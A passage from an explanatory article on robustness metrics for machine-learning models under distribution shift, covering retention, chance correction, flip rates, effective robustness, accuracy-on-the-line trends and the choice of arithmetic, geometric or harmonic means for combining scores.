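WaffleIron has a better mCE than SalsaNext but a worse mRR. Its low retention points to a real weakness under two of the eight corruptions. Under crosstalk from other lasers, its accuracy falls to 22.5%, against 40.2% for SalsaNext, and it is also well behind under motion blur. WaffleIron is more accurate under the other six.

SqueezeSegV2 also has a lower mRR than its predecessor, SqueezeSeg, even though it is more accurate on clean scans and under all eight corruptions. Its mRR is lower only because its clean accuracy improved by a larger proportion than its accuracy under corruption. Someone who chose between the two on mRR alone would pick the less accurate model.

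Developers can also raise retention by making clean performance worse. Kong and colleagues added two techniques to a strong baseline. One randomly varies the size of the 3D cells that the model sorts laser points into, and the other trains the model to give consistent answers when many of the points are missing. Together they raised mRR from 84.7% to 89.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.1%. Most of the gain came from average shifted accuracy, which rose by about 2.5 points. But if clean accuracy had stayed at 69.2%, the same shifted accuracy would have given an mRR of 88.3%, so the drop in clean accuracy accounts for 1.4 of the 5 points.

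### Weak models have little to lose

A model that is barely better than guessing can't get much worse. This makes it hard to interpret the common finding that better models are more fragile.

*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 849 multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five severity levels. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy (66.7%) and the largest drop (11.5 points), while Emu3-Chat had the lowest clean accuracy (35.2%) and the second-smallest drop (4.1 points). Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and absolute drop, calculated from the paper's results, is 0.86.

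Sui and colleagues suggest that stronger models may rely on fine visual details that blur destroys, while weaker ones use coarser features that survive. That is plausible, but the pattern could also arise just because the weaker models had fewer correct answers to lose. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy partly corrects for this, and the correlation between clean accuracy and the resulting drop rate is considerably weaker, at 0.55.

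Retention still flatters weak models on multiple-choice tests, because guessing produces some correct answers under any shift. Suppose a model's accuracy on four-choice questions falls from 40% to 30%. Its retention is 75%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so its margin above chance has fallen from 15 points to 5, and it has kept only 33% of that margin. The general formula, with g as the accuracy of guessing, is:

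chance-corrected retention = (S − g) / (C − g)

One way to justify this is to assume that the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy on four-choice questions is then k + (1 − k)/4. If the shift lowers accuracy from 40% to 30%, k falls from 20% to 6.7%, a loss of two thirds.

This correction could reverse the pattern in the vision-language results. If every question had four options, Emu3-Chat's retention would fall from 88% to 60%, and Qwen2.5-VL's only from 83% to 72%. The correlation between clean accuracy and the share lost would change from 0.55 to −0.45, so more accurate models would tend to be more robust. The exact figures depend on the real number of options, but because the correction can change the correlation's sign, the results are weak evidence that capability causes fragility.

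Chance correction has its own problems. Real models don't guess evenly, and always choosing the most common answer may beat the nominal chance level. The denominator is also tiny for models that score close to chance on clean data, so random variation in a few answers can change the ratio greatly. If a model scores below chance on clean data, the ratio is meaningless.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, use the uncorrected drop rate as one part of a larger score. They gave seven vision-language models science and mathematics questions with blurred, rotated, cropped or low-contrast pictures. These are some of their results on a set of chemistry questions, with retention calculated from the accuracies:

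| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 92.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 39.4% | 39.4% | 100.0% |

LLaVA-NeXT has perfect retention but answers fewer than half as many questions correctly as Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A model that ignored the pictures and answered from the text alone would also have perfect retention, so LLaVA-NeXT's score is not good evidence that it can read a blurred diagram. Among the other four models, the two most accurate also had the highest retention, the opposite of the pattern in the uncorrected 2025 results.

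Retention was useless on a harder chemistry test. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 13.0% on clean pictures and 17.8% on degraded ones, a retention of 137%. Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the clean questions right, so its retention is undefined. In a separate test that removes more and more of the picture, Rehman and Shafique count any improvement as a drop of zero. This prevents negative drop rates, but it also hides a sign that the clean score was too low to support a ratio.

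Setting a minimum clean performance before calculating retention is a sensible precaution. Zhu and colleagues started with nine language models and dropped three that performed poorly on ordinary prompts. They also left out two of the remaining models on four datasets where those models' output was meaningless. This removes the worst cases, but the score of a model that barely passes still can't fall as far as the others'.

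### Keeping the score and keeping the answers

Even a fair comparison of accuracies can miss a lot of instability. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with clean images. Blurring the images makes 15 of those answers wrong and 13 of the others right, for a new total of 68. Retention is 97%, but the model kept only 55 of its original 70 correct answers, or 79%. In general, the change in accuracy equals the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong, so many answers can change while accuracy stays nearly the same.

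Hendrycks and Dietterich measure such flips with ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or changes in some other way. The flip probability is the share of adjacent frames for which the model's top answer changes. For noise, they compare each frame with the clean image, since successive noisy frames are not steps in a gradual change. ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences in which the size of the image changed. The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's.

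One model can give steadier answers than another and still be less accurate on corrupted images. VGG-19 had a higher mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a lower average flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%). Flip probability counts every change of answer, whether or not either answer is correct. It is therefore easy to measure, because it requires no labels, but it also penalises a model for correcting a mistake.

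Sui and colleagues keep track of correctness and also look at confidence. Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. For each question, they calculate two quantities before and after corruption:

- The calibration error is 1 minus the model's confidence in its answer if the answer is right, and the confidence itself if the answer is wrong.
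- The uncertainty is the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means that it is evenly spread.

Let ΔC be the change in calibration error and ΔS the change in uncertainty. The score is −ΔC, minus a penalty of |ΔC · ΔS| in two cases. The penalty applies for overconfidence when calibration gets worse while uncertainty falls, and for hesitation when calibration improves while uncertainty rises. The score lies between −2 and 1, and higher is better.

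For example, suppose a model gives the right answer with 90% confidence, so its calibration error is 0.1. After the input is corrupted, it gives a wrong answer with 60% confidence and is more uncertain overall. Its calibration error is now 0.6, so its RAS is −0.5. If it had given the wrong answer with 95% confidence and its uncertainty had fallen by 0.1, its RAS would be −0.85 − (0.85 × 0.1), or about −0.94. Both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount, but a user is more likely to act on the confident one.

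The score helps explain why mild corruption sometimes raises a model's accuracy. For example, the accuracy of the model Idefics3 rose from 56.0% to 56.7% under the mildest level of image spatter. Sui and colleagues found that RAS was negative in every case where a mild corruption raised accuracy, so they attribute most of these gains to unstable predictions that happened to be correct. Idefics3 also had one of the worst scores on questions it had originally answered correctly, while its score improved on those it had got wrong.

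RAS adds much less when the aim is to rank models. Sui and colleagues emphasise that Falcon2-VLM and mPLUG-Owl3 swap first and third place when models are ranked by RAS instead of accuracy drop, but the two rankings have a correlation of 0.96 across all 13 models. RAS is also built from changes relative to the model's own clean results, so it still favours models that start low, such as Emu3-Chat, which comes second.

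Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, go further and argue that a robustness measure should not depend on task performance at all. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is useless, but they count it as robust because no shift can change its answers. They also require that a measure never rise as the shift gets stronger.

Their own measure, Posterior Agreement (PA), compares a model's outputs on clean and shifted versions of the same inputs, without using labels. The calculation has four steps:

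1. For each input, convert the model's score for each class into a probability proportional to exp(β × score). A large β puts nearly all the probability on the top class, and β = 0 makes every class equally likely.
2. For each pair of inputs, multiply the clean and shifted probabilities of each class and add up the products. This overlap is close to 1 if both versions strongly favour the same class and close to 0 if they strongly favour different ones.
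3. Multiply each overlap by the number of classes, K, take the logarithm and average over all pairs.
4. Find the value of β, shared by all inputs, that makes this average as large as possible. The maximum is the PA.

PA ranges from 0 to log K. If no answers change, raising β always increases the overlap, and PA approaches log K. If some answers change, a very large β would make their overlaps almost zero and the logarithms of those overlaps very negative, so the best β is smaller and PA is lower.

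A simple case makes this concrete. Suppose there are two classes, the gap between their scores is the same size for every input, and a share q of the answers flip, with q no more than one half. The formula then reduces to:

PA = log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, PA is 0.69 when nothing flips, 0.37 when 10% of answers flip and 0 when half do. Here PA contains the same information as the share of flipped answers. It becomes more informative when confidence varies, because a high-confidence flip lowers it more than a low-confidence one.

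Carvalho and colleagues tested PA on image classifiers under adversarial attack, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image to cause mistakes. PA and the share of failed attacks mostly ranked the classifiers alike. The main exception was a network with no defence, which looked better on the share of failed attacks than on PA, especially when only a few images were attacked. After a successful attack, this network was about as confident in its wrong answers as it had been in its right ones, which lowered its PA.

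They also used PA to choose between versions of a model trained on images with misleading correlations. The versions chosen by PA were usually more accurate under shift than those chosen by validation accuracy, by as much as 16.6 points, though in the worst case they were 2.8 points less accurate. But PA sometimes broke the requirement that it never rise as the shift gets stronger. When they changed a fifth property of the test images as well as the other four, accuracy fell while PA stayed about level or rose slightly. They think this depends on which features the model learned in training.

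Measures of answer consistency also require matched inputs. An experimenter can blur a photograph and compare the model's answers on the two versions, but a second hospital's tissue slides come from different patients, so they have no matching slides from the first hospital. Retention requires only the model's average score at each hospital.

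## Comparing a model with the trend across many models

Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the trend across a large group of models, rather than with one reference model or the model's own accuracy on clean data.

### How to calculate effective robustness

An experimenter first tests many ordinary models on clean and shifted data. Taori and colleagues used 78 image classifiers trained only on ImageNet, with no technique aimed at robustness. They then fitted a straight line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, after converting each accuracy x to its logit:

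logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

This is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of 2.2, and 99% has a logit of 4.6. The logit scale stretches out the differences near 100%, where one more point of accuracy can halve the number of errors, and it prevents the line from predicting accuracies above 100%. It also gave the best fit in practice. With slope w and intercept b, the calculation is:

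logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w × logit(clean accuracy) + b

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy

Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.4. A model with 80% clean accuracy has a logit of 1.386, so the line gives 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.4 = 0.848, which converts to 70% accuracy. If the model is right on 73% of the shifted data, its effective robustness is +3 points.

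The same line predicts 49.1% for a model with 60% clean accuracy and 82.9% for one with 90%. Models that match these predictions have an effective robustness of zero, although their retention ranges from 82% to 92%. In the earlier two-model example, A would be 5 points above this line and B 7 points below it.

### Why being above the line is not enough

Suppose a training technique changes a model's clean accuracy from 80% to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 70% to 55%. On the invented line, its effective robustness rises from 0 to 5.9 points, but the model is now 15 points less accurate under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy with the technique minus its shifted accuracy without it. They require both measures to be positive, because effective robustness can be positive when the technique has made the model worse,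 as it has here, and relative robustness can be positive when the technique has just made the model more accurate in general.

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to cause mistakes, often fails this double test. In one test, Taori and colleagues used short video clips from a dataset called ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They compared a model's accuracy on one frame of each clip with its accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the line on average, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training made their predictions steadier from frame to frame but lowered their accuracy so much that the ordinary network was still the better choice for these videos.

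### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that clean accuracy predicted the ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding, where 1 means every model is on the line). The fit was looser on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes (r² = 0.95), and on one of the sets of video frames (r² = 0.83).

Techniques that help with synthetic shifts mostly did not move models off the ImageNetV2 line. These are some of their results:

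| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted images (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 points |
| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 points |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 38.8% | +1.0 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on blurred images | 31.9% | 18.2% | +1.3 points |

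Training on distorted images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7. Among all the models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. (The last row is another reminder to check relative robustness. The blur-trained network is above the line, but it has lost more than half of its clean accuracy.)

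Robustness to synthetic corruptions transferred better to some other natural shifts. Its correlation with robustness on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 0.61. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. A high score on synthetic corruptions is therefore weak evidence about natural shifts in general, though it may be good evidence about a particular one.

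Language models need the same control for accuracy when shifts are compared in this way. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses regression to remove the part of a language model's scores on shifted test sets that clean performance predicts, then correlates what remains between pairs of test sets. Without the regression, the correlation would mostly show that a better model does better on every test set.

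The main exception in the image study was training on larger and more diverse datasets, though size alone did not explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained on smaller random samples of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images was 0.23 points below it. The gains on ImageNetV2 were also small. EfficientNet-L2, trained on the same 300 million images, was 1.1 points above the line, about as far as GoogLeNet, an ordinary network with no extra data. A one-point gap matters more at EfficientNet-L2's higher accuracy, but it is still hard to distinguish from the usual scatter.

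### When the trend holds

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same trend in more than 3,000 trained models and found it with small photographs of everyday objects, with satellite images and in a task where models estimate an object's position. On a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 photo dataset, the line explained 99.7% of the variance among 1,060 models, including neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours. Training for longer or on more of the same data moved a model along the line but not off it.

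They also worked out a simple case in which a line has to appear. Points from two classes lie around the centres μ and −μ in a space with d dimensions, with the same spread σ in every direction. A classifier with weights θ assigns each point to a class by the sign of θ·x. Its clean accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and then moves the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ (the other centre moves the opposite way). This gives:

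Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The last term is therefore close to zero, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. What remains is a straight line with slope α/γ. (Φ⁻¹ is called the probit, and it stretches the scale in nearly the same way as the logit.)

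The derivation also suggests that a model can leave the line if its training data contained information about the shift, because θ and Δ are then no longer independent. This may be why extra data helps only sometimes. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife camera photographs.

The line can also fit poorly if the shift changes the shape of the spread, not just its size. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained only 44% of the variance when the noise was independent in every pixel, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

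Some datasets have no useful trend line. One is the collection of tissue slides on which Koh and colleagues' tumour detector lost 23 points at a new hospital. Models with 95% clean accuracy on these slides had shifted accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. An experimenter could still fit a line and calculate distances from it, but the expected accuracy would be almost meaningless.

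The way people build a test set can also keep the trend from being a single straight line. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. They had to fit separate lines on either side of ResNet-50 because a single line would have given misleading values for effective robustness.

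### Models with different training data

Effective robustness assumes that one clean test set suits every model. This became a problem with CLIP, a type of model that is trained on captioned images and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. Even the clean ImageNet test set differs somewhat from such a model's training data.

Suppose a model has a shifted accuracy of 65%. If its clean accuracy is 80%, it is 5 points below the invented line. If the experimenter switches to a less suitable clean test, on which the model scores 70%, the expected shifted accuracy falls to 59% and the same model is 6 points above the line.

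*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found this reversal in practice. It compared ordinary ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, while the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the clean test was held-out YFCC images.

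Their solution is to use both clean tests and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

Here x and y are the model's accuracies on the two clean tests. This reduced the average effective robustness of the YFCC models over four shifted test sets from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, it fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. The predictions also became much more accurate. In the comparison between ImageNet and LAION models, the share of variance they explained on ImageNet-R rose from 21.6% to 98.2%.

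Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison takes training data into account. That is a fair conclusion about the training method, but someone who needs to classify sketches or sculptures can still benefit from the broader training data, even if accuracy on two clean tests accounts for the whole advantage. Even with two clean tests, some LAION models that were not used to fit the plane were 7.5 points above it on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8 points with a single clean test.

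The two-test method requires experimenters to know what data each model was trained on, so it can't be used for models with private training data. Experimenters also have to train enough models on each dataset, and on mixtures of the two, to fit the plane. If a training set is very large, the model may have already seen images like the "shifted" ones. People outside the company that makes a current commercial model may therefore be unable to identify a clean test for it with confidence.

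### Strong trends that hide failures

A strong positive trend seems to suggest that models rarely rely on spurious correlations, which are patterns that help on clean data but fail elsewhere. For example, a model might recognise an animal by the daylight in the photograph. If models got much of their clean accuracy from such shortcuts, we would expect some of the best ones to do badly under shift.

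Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that most of the leading test sets they examined are unsuitable for measuring reliance on shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work on the shifted data. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that a strong positive trend should not appear when these conditions hold, yet most of the test sets show one.

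The trend can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make clean and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. Effective robustness is then hard to interpret, because the line would predict higher shifted accuracy for a model that does worse on clean data.

A test set whose overall trend is positive can also contain subsets with a negative trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of a given size that minimized the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy, and checked the result on models that the search had not used.

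In one dataset, models predict whether a chest X-ray shows any medical finding, and the shifted images come from a different hospital system. The correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 shifted images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that did better on clean data therefore tended to do worse on about three quarters of the shifted images. The effect was much smaller in other datasets. In PACS, where the shifted images are sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 of 3,929 images.

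An algorithm that can choose among tens of thousands of images will find unusual subsets, so their existence alone would prove little. The checks make the result more convincing. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the algorithm was not just picking hard images. The negative correlation on X-rays also remained when the search and the check used different families of networks.

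It is less clear which patients the failures affect. One category of lung-lining abnormality was present in 68% of the X-ray subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small for a doctor to use in deciding which patients' results to distrust. The correlations were also positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, for vision-language models tested on the selected subsets without further training. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of robustness, because the clean and shifted images may both be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

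### Does robustness come with capability?

If clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy so well, a separate stability score may seem unnecessary. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument for language models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They claim that models become robust once they master a task, and that researchers could therefore put less effort into measuring robustness.

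The study tested nine open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large 3, on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two or four worked examples, three noise conditions (such as tabs in place of spaces) and two output randomness settings. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers matched. Across models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency score, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.05.

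Consistency differs from accuracy on shifted data, so the result can't show that a model will perform well on data from a new hospital or on a new kind of document.

The strong correlation also comes largely from differences between tasks. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, and models unsurprisingly gave steadier answers to easy questions. Someone choosing a model for one task needs to know whether accuracy predicts consistency among models on that task, and the evidence for this is weaker. On IMDB, all nine models had accuracies between 95% and 97%, but their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

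Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that consistency was far higher than it would be if each of the 24 answers had an independent chance of being right. For IMDB, that baseline was 33–54%. But errors are rarely independent. A model that gives the same wrong answers to the same three questions out of 100 every time, and gets the rest right, has 97% accuracy and 100% consistency. Beating this baseline shows that some questions are reliably easier for a model than others, which would be true of almost any model.

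They also use results from ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how much the score for each question varies. On one of its datasets, WikiTableQuestions, the correlation between performance and robustness across 14 models, calculated from the published scores, is 0.98. This supports their claim even within a single task. On FinQA, a harder dataset of financial questions, the correlation is −0.11, mainly because Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance (4%) and the highest robustness (63%). Without that model, the correlation is 0.61. A score that is nearly always zero counts as robust because it barely varies, so the measure has the same weakness as retention for models whose scores are low to begin with.

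The study gives a useful rule of thumb that a language model is likely to be steady under small changes of wording on tasks where it is almost always right. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit this to mild changes that preserve meaning, and they tested no closed models in their own experiments. Even within those limits, accuracy can't replace a stability score when two models are about equally accurate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

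## Averaging over metrics, severity levels and shifts

The single "shifted" result in most robustness scores is an average of many measurements. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested models that estimate one quantity from several sensors, such as heart rate from a wristband. They simulated ten kinds of sensor failure at 20 severity levels, in one sensor channel at a time. The heart-rate dataset has six channels, so each model has 10 × 20 × 6 = 1,200 error values on it. The benchmark has nine datasets in total.

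A single value per model has to combine results across severity levels, channels, failures and datasets. Even a plain average of the 1,200 values involves a choice of weights. It gives each severity level 5% of the weight and each kind of failure 10%, as if a slight drift and a completely stuck sensor were equally common and equally important.

### Severity levels

The simplest summary is the mean over severity levels, but it treats the levels of different shifts as comparable, and often they aren't. In Brandt and colleagues' test, a constant bias at severity 0.05 moves a sensor's readings by 0.15 standard deviations, while a stuck sensor at the same severity gives one unchanging reading and loses all of its information.

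*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each severity level alters an image. The steps between levels were uneven even within the ImageNet-C family of corruptions, and two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" had different severity scales. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tried to prevent this problem by using image similarity to set the strength of six new corruptions before testing any model, but at level 5 the new corruptions were still often harsher than the established ones.

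A higher severity level isn't always harder for a model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, a frosted-glass blur reduced accuracy most at the lowest of three levels. Chen and colleagues note similar reversals in their robot tests.

Some designers use the area under the degradation curve, which plots performance against severity. With P₁ to Pₙ as the results at severities s₁ to sₙ, the usual calculation is:

area = Σ ½(Pᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁)(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) / (sₙ − s₁)

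If the levels are evenly spaced, this is a mean in which the first and last levels count half as much as the others. The area is more useful when severity has a physical unit and the levels are unevenly spaced, because it weights each result by the range of severity around it.

The score also depends on where the curve starts. *ContextShift* (2026), a test of how object detectors rely on context, starts at the mildest shift and divides the area by clean performance, which makes the score a form of retention. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for testing robots that handle objects, starts at the clean result. With its four levels, the clean result gets one sixth of the weight, as much as the strongest perturbation, so a robot can raise its robustness score just by getting better at the undisturbed task.

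Suppose two robots both succeed in 90% of clean attempts. At three rising levels of perturbation, the first succeeds in 90%, 70% and 10% of attempts, and the second in 66% each time. Both have an area under the success-rate curve of 70%, although only the first collapses at the highest level. The plain mean over the three perturbed levels is 57% for the first and 66% for the second.

Another option is to report the severity at which performance falls below a limit. If the limit is 50%, the first robot falls below it between the second and third levels, and the second robot never does. If the limit is 68%, the second robot falls below it before the first level, and the first robot does so only after the second level. This is the most practical summary for an engineer with a real requirement, but without one, the choice of limit can decide the ranking. *Table2Image* (2024), which tests models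 on tables of data, reports the severity that causes a specified loss of performance, the area, and the result at the highest severity.

Brandt and colleagues' limit is the error of a rule that always predicts the average of the training data. They record the lowest severity at which any failure in any channel makes a model no better than this rule. These are some of their results for heart rate:

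| Model | Average error under failures (beats per minute) | Average error ÷ clean error | Severity at which it first does no better than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 5.27 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 9.65 | 1.31 | never |
| PatchTSMixer | 10.25 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| CatBoost | 11.46 | 1.27 | 0.95 |

A different model does best in each column. PatchTSMixer's error grows least on average, but at least one failure makes it useless at the lowest severity tested. The increase is small partly because its error on clean data is already about 9.3 beats per minute, nearly four times ModernTCN's.

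"Never" is the best possible result in the last column, but it isn't a number, so it can't be averaged. Brandt and colleagues therefore combine the datasets by averaging the models' ranks on this measure. The differences between those average ranks were not statistically significant.

### Three ways to average ratios

After combining the severity levels, the designer has to combine the shifts. Suppose model A has error rates of 10% and 40% on two shifts, and model B has 20% on both. The designer divides each error rate by a reference model's error rate on the same shift, then averages each model's two ratios, with a lower average being better. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the ratios divided by two, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, and the harmonic mean is two divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

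| Mean | Reference errors 10% and 40% | Reference errors 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A 1.00, B 1.25 | A 1.25, B 1.00 |
| Geometric | A 1.00, B 1.00 | A 1.00, B 1.00 |
| Harmonic | A 1.00, B 0.80 | A 0.80, B 1.00 |

The model that matches the reference wins in both cases with the arithmetic mean and loses in both with the harmonic mean. The geometric mean gives a tie whichever reference the designer chooses.

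Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued for the geometric mean when summarising computer speeds measured against a reference machine. They warned that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. The algebra is simple. If E₁ and E₂ are a model's errors and R₁ and R₂ are the reference's, then:

√(E₁/R₁ × E₂/R₂) = √(E₁E₂) / √(R₁R₂)

The denominator is the same for every model, so the choice of reference can't affect the order. The laser-scan models HARP-NeXt and MinkowskiNet each looked worse when the other was the reference, but their rankings now agree. HARP-NeXt's geometric mean is 0.92 with MinkowskiNet as the reference, and MinkowskiNet's is 1.08 with HARP-NeXt as the reference.

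Shchur and colleagues use the geometric mean in their skill scores for forecasting models. A model that halves the reference model's error on one task and doubles it on another gets a skill of zero, which seems fair. The ranking of models is independent of the reference only if every error ratio stays between their limits of 0.01 and 100.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". He took an example from Fleming and Wallace in which one program makes up 60% of the workload and another 40%. Processor X needs 20 units of time for the first and 40 for the second, while processor Y needs 10 and 80. The weighted average time is 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y is slower. But the weighted geometric mean is 26.4 for X and 23.0 for Y, so Y looks faster.

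The same objection applies to errors. If the two shifts in the earlier example are equally common, A gets 25% of inputs wrong and B gets 20% wrong, even though the geometric means of their error rates are equal. If a share p of the inputs come from the first shift, A's error rate is 40 − 30p percent and B's is 20%, so A is better only when p is above two thirds. This comparison requires an estimate of how common each shift is, but no reference model.

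The geometric mean is easier to defend when errors have no common unit. Brandt and colleagues use it to combine errors in heart rate, tyre temperature and air pollution, which cannot be meaningfully added. It also suits someone who values halving a small error as much as halving a large one.

A geometric mean is also zero whenever one of its values is zero, so a model with error rates of 0% and 90% scores better than a model with 1% on both. Setting a minimum for each ratio avoids this but makes the score depend on the minimum chosen. If a model's ratios are 0 and 1, a minimum of 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.10, and a minimum of 0.001 gives 0.03. If the score uses success rates instead, a single total failure reduces it to zero.

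The harmonic mean gives the correct average speed when each speed covers the same amount of work. In one of Smith's examples, a computer performs 100 million operations in one second and another 100 million in 1,000 seconds. Its speeds are 100 million and 0.1 million operations per second. Over the whole run it averages about 0.2 million, which is the harmonic mean, whereas the arithmetic mean is about 50 million.

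Designers of model benchmarks also use the harmonic mean to penalise weak results. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of language models on long texts, gives the example of a model that scores 90, 90 and 30. The arithmetic mean is 70 and the harmonic mean is 54 (the paper gives 50.6 for the latter, apparently by mistake). As *PRISM-VLM* (2026) explains, the effective weight of each score is inversely proportional to its square, so an extra point on the 30 counts nine times as much as an extra point on a 90.

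How much the choice of mean matters depends on how uneven each model's scores are. In *ATLAS*, switching between means moved none of the 26 models by more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM*, the arithmetic and harmonic rankings of 42 small vision-language models differed by up to ten places.

### Dividing before or after averaging

Smith's solution was to combine the raw results first and then divide by the reference. In the example with A and B, the average errors are 25% and 20%. A reference with errors of 10% and 40% also averages 25%, so A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.80. With the other reference, A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.00. B does better with both references, and its score is 20% lower than A's each time.

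This keeps the score interpretable as an expected error and stops the reference from affecting the ranking. However, it loses the adjustment for difficulty, which was the reason for using a reference on each shift. When all errors are percentages, the result is the ranking by average error.

The order of operations can also change the apparent size of an improvement. Suppose accuracy rises from 2% to 4% on one test and stays at 80% on another. The relative gains are 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, but average accuracy rises only from 41% to 42%, a relative gain of 2.4%. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which presents a method for improving language models' results, averages the relative gains to report a 36.1% improvement over its baseline, and makes clear that this is not a gain in percentage points.

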